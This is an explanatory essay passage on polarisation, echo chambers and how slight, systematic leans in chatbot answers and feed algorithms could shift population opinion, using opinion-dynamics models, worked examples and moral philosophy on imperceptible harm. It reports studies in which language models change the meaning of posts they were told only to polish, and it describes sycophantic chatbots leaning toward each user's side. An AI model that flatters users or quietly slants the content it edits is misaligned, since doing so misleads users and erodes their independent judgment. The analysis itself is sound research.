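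It is also unclear whom people have in mind when they answer the question. Fiorina cites research in which people asked about "Republicans" or "Democrats" seemed to think of politicians and television personalities rather than their neighbours. In other studies he cites, people rated ordinary supporters less harshly. Some of their beliefs about these supporters are badly wrong. In one survey, Republicans estimated that 38% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6% were. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) calls such exaggeration "false polarization" and reports that it intensifies resentment even when the real divisions are moderate.

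These are good reasons not to treat a low rating as hatred, but they don't easily explain the trend. A constant habit of cheering for one's own side would produce a constant gap, but the gap has roughly doubled. Fiorina's more serious objection is that the thermometer may measure disagreement about policy as much as emotion. Sorting has made the parties more distinct, and a voter who disagrees with the other party about more things has more reasons to give it a low rating. *Beyond Observational Relationships*, by Gidron, Adams and colleagues, reports an experiment in ten countries which found that policy disputes cause affective polarisation. Researchers can therefore measure opinions and feelings separately, but a change in one may well change the other.

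### Bubbles without polarisation, and the reverse

People can see a narrow range of views without becoming polarised, because polarisation concerns what they think or feel. If a feed showed all ten people only articles in favour of moderate tax rises, their opinions might well converge. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, found something similar in 991 simulations of social networks, each with 100 AI agents. When the agents had similar personalities, they formed what the paper calls "consensual echo chambers", with little variety of opinion and little contact between agents who still differed. When their personalities varied, their opinions were more spread out but they were less divided into camps. Simulated agents are weak evidence about people, but the result shows that a network can score high on one of these measures and low on the other.

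People can also become polarised without narrow exposure. Two neighbours can watch the same televised debate and each come away thinking worse of the other's candidate. Bruns describes committed partisans who read opposing news in order to attack it, so they see varied news and still strongly dislike the other side. Affective polarisation in the United States was rising well before personalised feeds existed, so filter bubbles in the strict sense can't have started the trend, although cable television and talk radio may have narrowed what some Americans heard in those years.

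### Whether polarisation is harmful

Disagreement is a normal part of democracy, and voters would have little to choose between if parties offered the same policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that some philanthropists regard polarisation itself as a by-product of change towards a more just world. A civil rights campaign, for example, may divide the public for years before it wins. Good Authority argues that when two parties move apart on policy, their supporters can reasonably like the opposing party less.

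The usual worry about issue polarisation is that the stakes of losing become too high. Young and colleagues write that if two camps want very different things from government, their supporters may encourage a party to rewrite the rules to keep its opponents out of power. The worry about affective polarisation is that people who despise their opponents may stop thinking that those opponents deserve equal rights. Stray and colleagues cite research that links affective polarisation to political intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and political violence, but they acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for the links to undemocratic attitudes and violence. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* describes a similar split among scholars, with a cautious group in between.

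Much of the evidence for harm is correlational. People who rate the other party lower also tend to be less tolerant of it, but a belief that the other party is dangerous could cause both. The study described by the University of Bergen avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in nine democracies. A third of the participants read that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common, then wrote down at least three similarities. Where the exercise worked, it warmed feelings towards the other side by 3 to 10 degrees. Overall, those who did the exercise also became less willing to discriminate against political opponents and more supportive of democratic rights.

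In the United States, the exercise had no clear effect on feelings, so it couldn't show what warmer feelings would do. Earlier American experiments did warm people's feelings towards the other party, but found little or no change in support for democratic norms. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers behind the nine-country study, warns against generalising from the United States, where attitudes may have hardened too much for a short exercise to move them. That is plausible, but the American results could also mean that the harm is smaller than expected. The evidence on violence is weaker still. The exercise did not reduce support for aggression against opponents, but so few participants supported it to begin with that there was little room for a fall.

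## How acceptable interactions can add up to a social effect

A single post or chatbot answer can contribute to polarisation, but perhaps too little for anyone to object. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. But over many sessions, the chatbot may keep endorsing the same interpretation until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

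That example concerns one person's view of the people around them. Applied to the opinions of a whole population, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each response passes any reasonable standard for a single response.
2. The responses lean systematically, either all in one direction or towards each user's own side.
3. Exposure to them moves people's opinions slightly.
4. These movements last, or recur with further use, and other influences do not cancel them.
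5. So the population's opinions change, although no single response looks faulty.

The argument also applies to feeds. If every post is acceptable, any lean in the feed comes from how often it shows each kind of post.

### How acceptable answers can lean

The first two premises are compatible because many questions have several good answers. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether taxes should rise, and it gives the main arguments on both sides. It has to put one side first, and either order is acceptable. If 70 answers in 100 open with the case for a rise, the chatbot leans towards that side overall, but even a strict reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single answer.

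Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found a related lean in edited text. They told language models from five families to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving the posts' voice and meaning. They excluded rewrites that changed sides, because an author would be unlikely to publish them, but the remaining rewrites still showed a lean. For instance, one of Google's Gemma models made posts about feminism and abortion more favourable on average, and posts about atheism less favourable.

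Some of these rewrites would fail a careful check. In the paper's opening illustration, a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education, and the model turns this into an appeal to embrace AI's potential. An editor told to preserve the meaning shouldn't do that. The premise that every response is acceptable is therefore safer when a model leans through order, selection or emphasis, because there is no original text to compare the response with. Software rather than human readers scored the posts. Eight of the nine models were open-weight, so the big commercial chatbots may lean by different amounts.

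### Random errors and shared leans

A lean matters more than an ordinary mistake because averaging over many conversations doesn't remove it. Suppose researchers score each answer about taxes for how strongly it favours a rise, with 0 as balanced, and the scores vary randomly with an SD of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average error over n conversations is typically about 10 ÷ √n points. If the chatbot also leans 0.5 points towards the rise in every conversation, that 0.5 stays in the average however large n is.

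| Number of conversations | Typical size of the average random error | Shared lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

In one conversation, the lean is a twentieth of the random variation, so about 52 answers in 100 favour the rise, compared with 50 without it. Averaged over a million conversations, the random variation almost cancels out, and the lean is fifty times as large as what remains.

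If a million voters each consult a different friend, the friends' prejudices will partly cancel out, but if they all consult the same AI model, they all get the same prejudice.

Competition between companies may not solve this by balancing left-leaning models with right-leaning ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families leaned in broadly similar directions, possibly because companies train them on much the same internet text. Someone who switches from one chatbot to another may therefore get the same lean again.

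A chatbot that leans towards each user's own side can divide people even if its average lean is zero. Suppose its answers lean 0.5 points left for left-wing users and 0.5 points right for right-wing users. If the two groups are the same size, the average lean is zero, but the groups receive answers a full point apart. If their opinions follow the answers, they will polarise. A sycophantic chatbot could produce this pattern.

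### Whether small nudges change anyone's mind

The argument requires only the average to move, so it can hold even though many people have stable political opinions that a slight difference in emphasis seems too weak to change. Suppose slanted answers leave 999 readers in 1,000 unaffected and change the vote of one who was undecided. Ten million readers would then produce 10,000 changed votes.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applies the same reasoning to a shop that orders another 25 chickens whenever it has sold 25. Most purchases don't change the order. But a customer who doesn't know the day's total has about a 1 in 25 chance of determining whether the shop orders another 25, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken ordered.

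Kagan accepts that this reasoning fails for a customer who is certain that the day's sales will not be a multiple of 25. Similarly, slanted answers would change no votes if every reader had firmly decided how to vote. Experiments on feeds and chatbots can test whether enough people are open to persuasion, and they have mostly shown small effects.

### Whether the effects last

*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI developers should aim for, asserts that small nudges in single interactions, such as a 1% bias towards telling users what they want to hear, "compound across the population". But a bias doesn't compound just because many people encounter it. A million conversations contain a thousand times as much bias as a thousand conversations, but they also reach far more people, so the effect on each person may be no larger. That effect grows only if the shifts in the person's opinion accumulate.

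How far small effects accumulate depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose a week of chatbot use moves a user's opinion by 0.02 SD. If nothing faded, the total after a year would be 52 × 0.02, or about 1 SD, enough to move someone from the median to about the 85th percentile. Changes that large would be hard to overlook. If a tenth of the accumulated effect fades before the next week's use, the total levels off at 0.02 ÷ 0.1, or 0.2 SD. If half fades, it levels off at 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 0.04 SD. If all of it fades within the week, the shift never exceeds 0.02 SD, but it recurs for as long as the person keeps using the chatbot.

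Repeated use doesn't always have a cumulative effect. Li and colleagues cite a four-week randomised trial that tested how different ways of talking to a chatbot, and different kinds of conversation, affected users' psychological and social wellbeing. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so it may not have been the cause. The trial is only indirect evidence about politics.

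Li and colleagues also point out that a later reply can correct an earlier one. The user who has come to distrust other people might ask a slightly different question the next day and get an answer that undoes the damage.

The other objection to this premise is that other influences, such as families, employers, newspapers and political campaigns, make a chatbot's influence negligible. Their effects may be far larger, but a large influence doesn't necessarily cancel a small one. Suppose campaign advertising moves average opinion up by 5 points one month and down by 5 the next, while a chatbot's lean adds 0.5 points throughout. In both months, opinion is 0.5 points higher than it would have been without the lean.

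Something has to respond to the lean to cancel it. Users might notice it and discount the answers, journalists might expose it, or the developer might retrain the model. The effect could also shrink or grow as users influence their friends and users' behaviour influences the system.

### What a small shift does to a large population

Suppose a population's opinions on taxes follow a bell curve. About 2.28% of people are then more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average, wanting far higher taxes than most. If everyone's opinion moves up by 0.1 SD, everyone who was more than 1.9 SD above the average is now past the old 2 SD line, and the share above that line rises to 2.87%. In a population of 100 million, that is about 590,000 more people.

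| What happens | Share beyond the upper 2 SD line | Share beyond the lower 2 SD line |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| Everyone moves up by 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 1.79% |
| Each half moves 0.1 SD away from the middle | 2.87% | 2.87% |

When everyone moves up, the lower extreme loses about 490,000 people, so the total number at the extremes hardly changes. If the lean is instead towards each user's own side, and moves each half of the population 0.1 SD away from the middle, both extremes grow, by nearly 1.2 million people in total.

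These figures sound more dramatic than they are, because each of the 590,000 people moved by only 0.1 SD and so was already close to the line. Crossing it matters only if something else changes there, such as their willingness to vote for a fringe party. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that small changes can have large effects because thresholds are common in societies. But the paper's example is a group of hackers for whom a little permissible technical help makes an attack feasible, which is weak evidence about political opinions. Real opinions also may not follow a bell curve, and fewer people would cross the line if fewer were near it.

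The same shift moves more people across a threshold near the middle of the distribution. If a referendum is evenly split, moving everyone 0.1 SD towards "yes" raises support to 54%. But in Pew's October survey, only 8% of American adults used chatbots for election information. If only these people moved, and they started out evenly divided, support would rise to about 50.3%, enough to decide only a very close vote.

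### Whether the argument commits a fallacy

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that a whole must have the same properties as its parts. Every atom in a chair is invisible, for example, but the chair isn't. A critic might suspect this mistake in an argument that slightly slanted answers add up to a change in society.

Small changes in individual opinions can add up to a change across a population. The average change is the sum of everyone's changes divided by the number of people, so if most people move a little in one direction and few move back, the average moves too. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed in *What We Together Do* (1988) that if each of us is old, we can't together be young, but if each of us is weak, we may together be strong. Influence on opinion is more like strength than age because its effects on individuals add up.

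The fallacy is easier to find in the opposite argument, that a chatbot must be harmless to society because each of its responses is acceptable. Großmann makes a similar point by saying that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems which each behave as intended can still produce bad results together. One reason Großmann gives, correctly, is that even a very low failure rate will produce many failures over millions of uses. This differs from the argument here because a reviewer could identify each of those failures, whereas a shared lean can have an effect without any.

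Evidence could still refute the argument. It would fail for a chatbot if a large sample of its answers showed no lean, either overall or for any political group. It would also fail if a long randomised experiment found that regular users ended up with the same opinions as non-users. The experiment would have to be large enough to detect a small difference, and the users must not have influenced the non-users.

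Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that opinions change, and that may not be harmful. Li and colleagues stress that people often seek advice in order to change their beliefs or behaviour. If chatbots gradually corrected a common mistake about vaccines, the same five steps would describe a benefit. Calling the change harmful requires a separate reason, for example that it makes people less accurate, more hostile or less able to judge for themselves.

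### Whether an imperceptible contribution can be wrong

If the combined effect is harmful, someone responsible for one of the responses could still say that it made no noticeable difference to anybody. Parfit tests this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases a painful stimulus on each of a thousand victims. By the end, the victims are in severe pain, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects don't count, none of these "harmless torturers" has done anything wrong, which seems absurd.

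In the 1988 paper, Parfit argued that each press does make the pain slightly worse, even if the victim can't notice the difference, and that tiny increases for many people add up to a significant total. Parfit had previously considered blaming the torturers for what they do together, but came to think this unnecessary. Suppose a torturer's nephew visits and finds the machines already halfway up, either because the torturers have been at work or because lightning has caused a short circuit. The nephew's press would do the same to the victims in both cases, so Parfit thought the moral objection to it was the same too.

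Nefsky (2023) likewise argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that belonging to a group is not enough to explain why a person should act. Suppose thousands of people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. Telling one of them to "do your part" is convincing only if their pint could help.

Parfit's answer depends on the claim that pain can get worse without feeling worse, which many people doubt. Kagan doubts it too, and argues that the case as described is impossible. If someone asked a victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting, the answer would be "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so it must change at some setting. At least one press therefore makes a perceptible difference, and a torturer can't be sure that it isn't theirs. The philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr objects that the points at which something changes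 need not be perceptible.

*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) offers a reply that avoids this dispute. Suppose a machine has settings from 0 (no discomfort) to 1,000 (horrible discomfort). The torturers' excuse relies on the claims that no setting is worse for the victim than the one just below it, and that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed not to leave the victim worse off.

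Now suppose a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets determines the setting. Under plan A, ticket 1 gives setting 0, ticket 2 gives setting 1, and so on up to setting 999. Under plan B, each ticket gives a setting one higher, from 1 to 1,000. If no setting is worse than the one just below it, then plan B leaves the victim no worse off whichever ticket comes up, so switching from A to B must be permissible.

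But the two plans give the same chance of every setting from 1 to 999. They differ only in the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance, which brings no discomfort under plan A and horrible discomfort under plan B. Plan B is clearly worse for the victim, so switching to it isn't permissible. At least one of the two claims must therefore be false, and the excuse fails. Elga's argument doesn't depend on whether victims can judge their own pain accurately. It also doesn't address the different excuse that the chance of making a difference is too small to matter.

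The torturers' excuse is weaker still for a chatbot developer. Each torturer controls one button, whereas a developer chooses the model that produces all of its chatbot's responses, which is more like pressing all thousand buttons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot to behave, says that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same.

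Responsibility is harder to divide when several companies' models lean the same way. A voter whose opinions had drifted after years of using different chatbots could hardly show which one caused the change. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, argues that Parfit's cases make such problems look too simple, because in real life people seldom know which acts combined to cause a harm. She prefers to ask whether an act increased the risk of harm. She cites a Michigan lawsuit over DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors once prescribed to pregnant women. Nobody could trace each victim's injury to a particular manufacturer, so the court divided liability among the manufacturers by their share of the state's market.

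## Social networks and feedback loops

People pass on opinions they have picked up from others, and recommender systems learn from what people click. Either process can amplify a small slant in AI-written text or gradually remove it. Researchers study both processes with models of opinion dynamics, which are sets of rules for how people change one another's opinions.

### Averaging with the neighbours

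The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed one of the simplest models of how opinions spread through a social network in 1974. In the model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. They normally end up agreeing as long as everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, whereas real communities can argue about abortion for decades without reaching agreement.

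In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a reason for disagreement to last, which is that people never quite let go of the view they started with. Each person follows this rule:

x_i(t+1) = λx_i(0) + (1 − λ) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour), and x_i(0) is their starting opinion. Stubbornness, λ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that people give to their starting opinion. W_ij is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. Each person's shares add up to 1, and Σ_j sums over everyone in the network.

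Suppose someone starts at 0.8, has a λ of 0.2 and pays equal attention to two friends at 0.4 and 0.6. The friends' average is 0.5, so this person moves to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.56. The friends update their opinions too, and everyone repeats the calculation until opinions settle. They usually settle at different values, because each person keeps giving some weight to their own starting opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that experiments with people and real-world data support the model.

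Averaging can't make a population more extreme, because nobody ends up outside the range of the starting opinions. Becoming more extreme requires an influence from outside that range.

### An AI between the speakers

In the version by Tsirtsis and colleagues, an AI alters each message on its way from one person to another. Person i no longer hears x_j, the opinion person j holds, but f(x_j), the opinion that comes across after the AI has edited or explained the message:

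x_i(t+1) = λx_i(0) + (1 − λ) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t)), with f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The number m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion the AI keeps. The AI pulls every message towards its neutral point ν, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, a message at 0.5 comes out at 0.53 and a message at 0.9 comes out at 0.89. The paper compares the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody and whose own opinion never changes.

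The tests of edited posts described earlier measured f. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that, in a collection of tweets, the Gemma model shifted posts in favour of their subject on five of six topics. The five included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may come from a general tendency to sound positive rather than a party preference.

A model's stated opinion poorly predicts how it will edit posts. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed a favourable opinion but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. Telling models to take a more conservative viewpoint also weakened and even reversed the shift in favour of abortion.

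### How a network enlarges the shift

An invented example shows how the shift can grow. Everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. In the first round, the AI moves every message from 0.5 to 0.53. People give 80% of their weight to what they hear and the rest to their starting opinions, so they move to 0.524. In the second round, the AI moves messages expressing this new opinion to about 0.552, and people move to 0.541. The third round takes them to 0.554. The pull of their starting opinions grows as they move away from them, and they settle near 0.586. The final shift is 0.086, nearly three times the 0.03 shift in the first messages.

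Tsirtsis and colleagues proved a formula for this, assuming that everyone is equally stubborn and that everyone's total influence on others is the same. The final shift in the average equals the one-off shift in messages multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

In the example, this factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or 2.86. If people were more stubborn, with λ at 0.6, the factor would be 0.4 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.63, and the final shift would be only 0.019. So a network can also shrink the effect. With m at 0.9, it enlarges the effect only if λ is below about 0.47.

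The researchers then ran the model on part of Twitter's real follower network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They used the Gemma model's measured edits for f and assumed that a fixed share of users always let the AI edit their posts. When 60% did so, the average opinion on abortion moved in the AI's direction by up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The movement was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

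The figure of 8.9 is the highest from a range of settings, and it depends on people being easily swayed. In the simple formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, so reaching 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1 or less. The simulation used a more complicated f, so this limit doesn't strictly apply, but the shift grew as users became less stubborn. The simulation used a real network, but random numbers for the users' opinions and stubbornness. LinkedIn has withdrawn the post-improving button that was the paper's main example of such editing.

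### Two groups, two AIs

In that model, all users get the same AI. A small change to the example, invented here and not a result from the paper, shows what personalisation could do. Suppose there are two equal groups, one starting at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, and each hears only its own members. As before, λ is 0.2 and m is 0.9.

| Where the AI pulls messages | Group that starts at 0.6 | Group that starts at 0.4 | Gap | Overall average |
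|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Each group towards its own side (ν = 0.8 and 0.2) | 0.657 | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.5 |
| Both groups towards the middle (ν = 0.5) | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.5 |
| Both groups towards 0.8 | 0.657 | 0.514 | 0.143 | 0.586 |

An AI that pulls each group toward its own side widens the gap between them by more than half, and one that pulls both groups toward the middle narrows it by more than a quarter. The overall average is 0.5 in both cases, so a researcher who tracked only the average would miss both changes. In this model, an AI widens the gap only if it treats the two groups differently, and the last row shows that a shared AI narrows it even when heavily biased.

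The result also depends on how much attention people pay to each group. Without any AI, the gap shrinks to 0.04 if everyone pays equal attention to both. Adding an AI that edits posts towards each writer's own side then changes nothing, because everyone reads the same mix of posts and the opposite slants cancel out. But if the AI instead slants its summaries of posts towards each reader's own side, the gap more than doubles, to about 0.09. Contact between the groups therefore protects better against slanted writing tools than against slanted reading tools.

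X's "Explain this post" button asks Grok to give the background to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it with X's published instructions and tried it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. For the posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements backed the post's position and 10% opposed it. For the posts opposing abortion rights, most of the statements backed the post's position and 4% opposed it. They traced this imbalance to one of X's four guidelines, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". The explanations depend on the post rather than the reader, but someone who sees mostly like-minded posts would probably get mostly like-minded explanations.

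### When people stop listening

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people give a neighbour's opinion the same weight however much they disagree with it. Bounded-confidence models instead assume that people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own.

Suppose six people hold opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each listens to anyone whose opinion is within 0.25 of their own. The three lowest hear only one another and move to their average, 0.2, while the three highest move to 0.8. The two groups stay there because they are now 0.6 apart. If everyone listens to opinions within 0.45, however, the people at 0.3 and 0.7 can hear each other. They move towards the middle, the others follow, and all six reach 0.5 in four rounds.

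In such models, whether a population reaches consensus or splits into clusters depends on how much disagreement its members will tolerate. Bin Tareaf traces this classic finding to work by Guillaume Deffuant and co-authors in 2000, and also cites later work in which algorithmic selection made the splits worse. In the example, this could happen if, for instance, a feed kept the people at 0.3 and 0.7 from seeing each other's posts. The two camps would then form even at the higher tolerance, although those two people would have been willing to listen to each other.

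When the six people split into camps, their opinions cluster but don't become more spread out. Their average distance from the middle is 0.3 both before and after the split. For the spread to grow, a model must include an outside pull, such as a slanted AI, or a rule that people move away from opinions they reject.

### When a recommender learns from its own output

A feed can also create a loop with a single user, because it learns from choices that its own recommendations have shaped. The sleep campaign on a short-video platform, described earlier, probably revealed such a loop.

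Suppose a feed shows someone 100 political posts a week, and the person always clicks on 60% of the left-leaning posts and 50% of the right-leaning ones. The feed starts with 50 posts of each kind, then sets each week's mix to match the previous week's clicks. In the first week, 30 of the 55 clicks (54.5%) are on left-leaning posts, so about 55 of the 100 posts in the second week lean left.

| Week | Left-leaning posts shown | Clicks on left-leaning posts | Clicks on right-leaning posts |
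|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 55 | 33 | 23 |
| 3 | 59 | 35 | 20 |
| 6 | 71 | 43 | 14 |
| 11 | 86 | 52 | 7 |

By week 11, 88% of the clicks are on left-leaning posts. The user still has the same mild preference, but the log looks like a committed partisan's.

The feed counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each kind of post. A better system would divide each kind's clicks by the number of times it was shown, and would get the true rates of 60% and 50% every week. But if it then ranked posts by expected click rate, left-leaning posts would still dominate the top of the feed.

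Variety weakens the loop. If the feed chooses 20 of the 100 posts at random, half from each side, and fills the other 80 places according to clicks, the left-leaning share levels off at about 66%. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar remedy in a model where the feed also changes people's opinions. In that model, the loop turns a small initial difference between two groups into a large one. Occasionally recommending something that differs from the user's opinion keeps people away from the extremes, though the platform has to weigh this against engagement.

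The strength of such loops depends on how much content changes people's opinions. In the simulations in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025), content at many of the possible positions had little effect on opinions, and some starting distributions of opinion polarised more easily than others. Content creators may also adapt to the recommender. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes an earlier model in which users and creators adjusted to each other until only a few distinct groups of opinion remained.

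In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the feedback loop using real purchase histories from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommendation algorithms in turn over two simulated years, retraining them every month on the simulated users' choices. They also varied how often users picked from the recommendations, from never to always.

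At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations listened to more varied music. Amazon customers who relied more on them also bought slightly more varied products with most algorithms. But the Amazon customers' purchases also became more similar to one another's, and with three of the algorithms the overlap more than doubled between no use of recommendations and full use. A recommender can therefore broaden each person's choices while making choices across the population more alike.

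The variety of each simulated user's choices also fell steadily, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the feedback loop. However, it fell in a similar way when users ignored all recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The most likely reason is the rule for users' independent choices, which built in habit by drawing 40% of the options from things the user had already chosen often. The study covered shopping and music, and people may not choose political news in the same way.

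### Simulated users that can talk

All these models represent opinions as numbers and people's behaviour as fixed rules. Researchers have begun to replace the rules with language models, which simulate people with particular backgrounds and can generate arguments in words.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Some groups had four very similar people and others had seven more varied ones. Over seven rounds, the simulated people heard one another's views, and in most conditions they also consulted a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral. It received no information about the user, a profile with details such as religion, or the user's previous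 answer.

The outcome was how much a chatbot changed a group's final average rating on a five-point scale, compared with having no chatbot. In the varied groups, a neutral chatbot with no user information changed the rating by 0.07 points, and a disagreeing one by 0.12. Giving the disagreeing chatbot a user profile raised this to 0.21, about a twentieth of the scale's range. Profiles increased an agreeing chatbot's influence by a smaller amount and a neutral one's very little, so in this simulation personalisation mattered mainly when the chatbot took a side.

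The neutral chatbot had a larger effect, 0.12 points, in the groups of similar people. Grisold and Schneider think this is because such groups reinforce their own views and a neutral chatbot pulls them back. They suggest that regulators might require chatbots to be neutral, though they acknowledge this could reduce the variety of opinion. The same trade-off appeared in the two-group example, where pulling everyone to the middle narrowed the gap.

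The reported measure can't confirm that explanation, because it records the size of each change but not its direction. A group that became more moderate would count the same as one that became more extreme. Because the measure ignores direction, random variation alone also produces a difference above zero, so part of the 0.07 may be noise.

The University of Amsterdam simulation mentioned earlier, described in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), examined whom people follow on a social network. It had 500 users with backgrounds taken from the American National Election Studies, and GPT-4o-mini decided what each user posted and reposted and whom they followed. Half of every timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the other half consisted of popular posts by strangers, chosen without regard to the user's politics.

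The network still split along party lines. The measure of this split was cross-party follows minus same-side follows, divided by total follows, which gives −1 if nobody follows the other side. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed on the same side. Users with more partisan profiles also had slightly more followers.

When Larooij and Törnberg showed strangers' posts in chronological order, attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user's average follower count fell from 203 to 56. But the partisan split did not shrink, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. Showing more posts from the other party had little effect, because users kept engaging with their own side. Favouring posts that showed empathy or careful reasoning reduced the split most, but 87% of follows were still between users on the same side.

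The study's explanation is a feedback loop that doesn't need a personalising algorithm. Users repost what fits their politics, the reposts introduce their followers to new accounts, and the followers also use politics to decide which of these accounts to follow. The study measured follows and reposts, not changes in opinion, so it shows how an echo chamber could form but not whether anyone's views would change inside it.

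### Whether simulated people behave like people

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss one of 107 topics, with each person chatting to the other three in turn. They then had language models replay discussions as the participants' "digital twins", starting from the same backgrounds and opinions.

The twins agreed with one another more readily than the people did. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points among the people and by 0.34 among twins based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. One participant at first firmly rejected the claim that major news organisations do a good job, and was still complaining about their bias in the last round. That participant's twin said it had changed its mind and ended at the opposite end of the scale. Training the model on other groups'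 real discussions reduced the fall to 0.06, much closer to the human figure, but did not remove all the differences in how opinions changed.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The Friedkin–Johnsen model described most of the AI agents in its discussions well, but their average openness to others' opinions was over 80% (λ below 0.2). If people are more stubborn than that, as the results from human groups suggest, a network of AI agents will exaggerate how much a slanted chatbot's influence grows.

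In simulations of LLM agents, the choice of model can matter more than the structure of the network. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half started by strongly agreeing that it does and half by strongly disagreeing. When the agents ran on a small Llama model, most moved towards agreement unless each side talked only to itself. When they ran on a small Gemma model, the population stayed evenly split for 100 rounds, however much the two sides mixed. The Gemma agents began to move as well once the researchers told them what their neighbours thought.

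Even the layout of the instructions can change the outcome, and it is hard to know in advance which details matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They described the agents' character in either a paragraph or a bulleted list with the same meaning. The list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but the difference was about 1 point with a DeepSeek model. In a simulated social network, by contrast, changing how much the agents remembered had no significant effect.

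Ye and colleagues conclude that a simulation used only to suggest a hypothesis needs modest checks, one used to explain why something happens needs more, and one used to recommend a policy needs the most. Grisold and Schneider used three models and present their results as hypotheses to test on people. The models' results mostly agreed on which kinds of chatbot had more influence (correlations of 0.65 to 0.96), but agreed much less about individual statements (0.30 to 0.38). The general pattern is therefore more believable than any prediction about a particular issue.

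Simulations are most useful for testing claims about what is possible. For example, a simulated network that divides without a personalising algorithm disproves the claim that online communities need one to divide, provided its users choose whom to follow roughly as people do. But Cau and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents overstate people's preference for others like themselves, so the Amsterdam network may be more divided than a human one would be. The digital twins, by contrast, were too quick to agree. Because the errors run in both directions, no simple correction can turn a simulated effect into an estimate for real people.

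## What feed algorithms do to political attitudes

Field experiments change what real people see in their own feeds, which avoids the problem of unrealistic simulated users. Some switch a platform's ranking algorithm off or on, and others leave it running but change which posts appear near the top. The first large experiments found no effect on political attitudes, but several later ones have found small effects.

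### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

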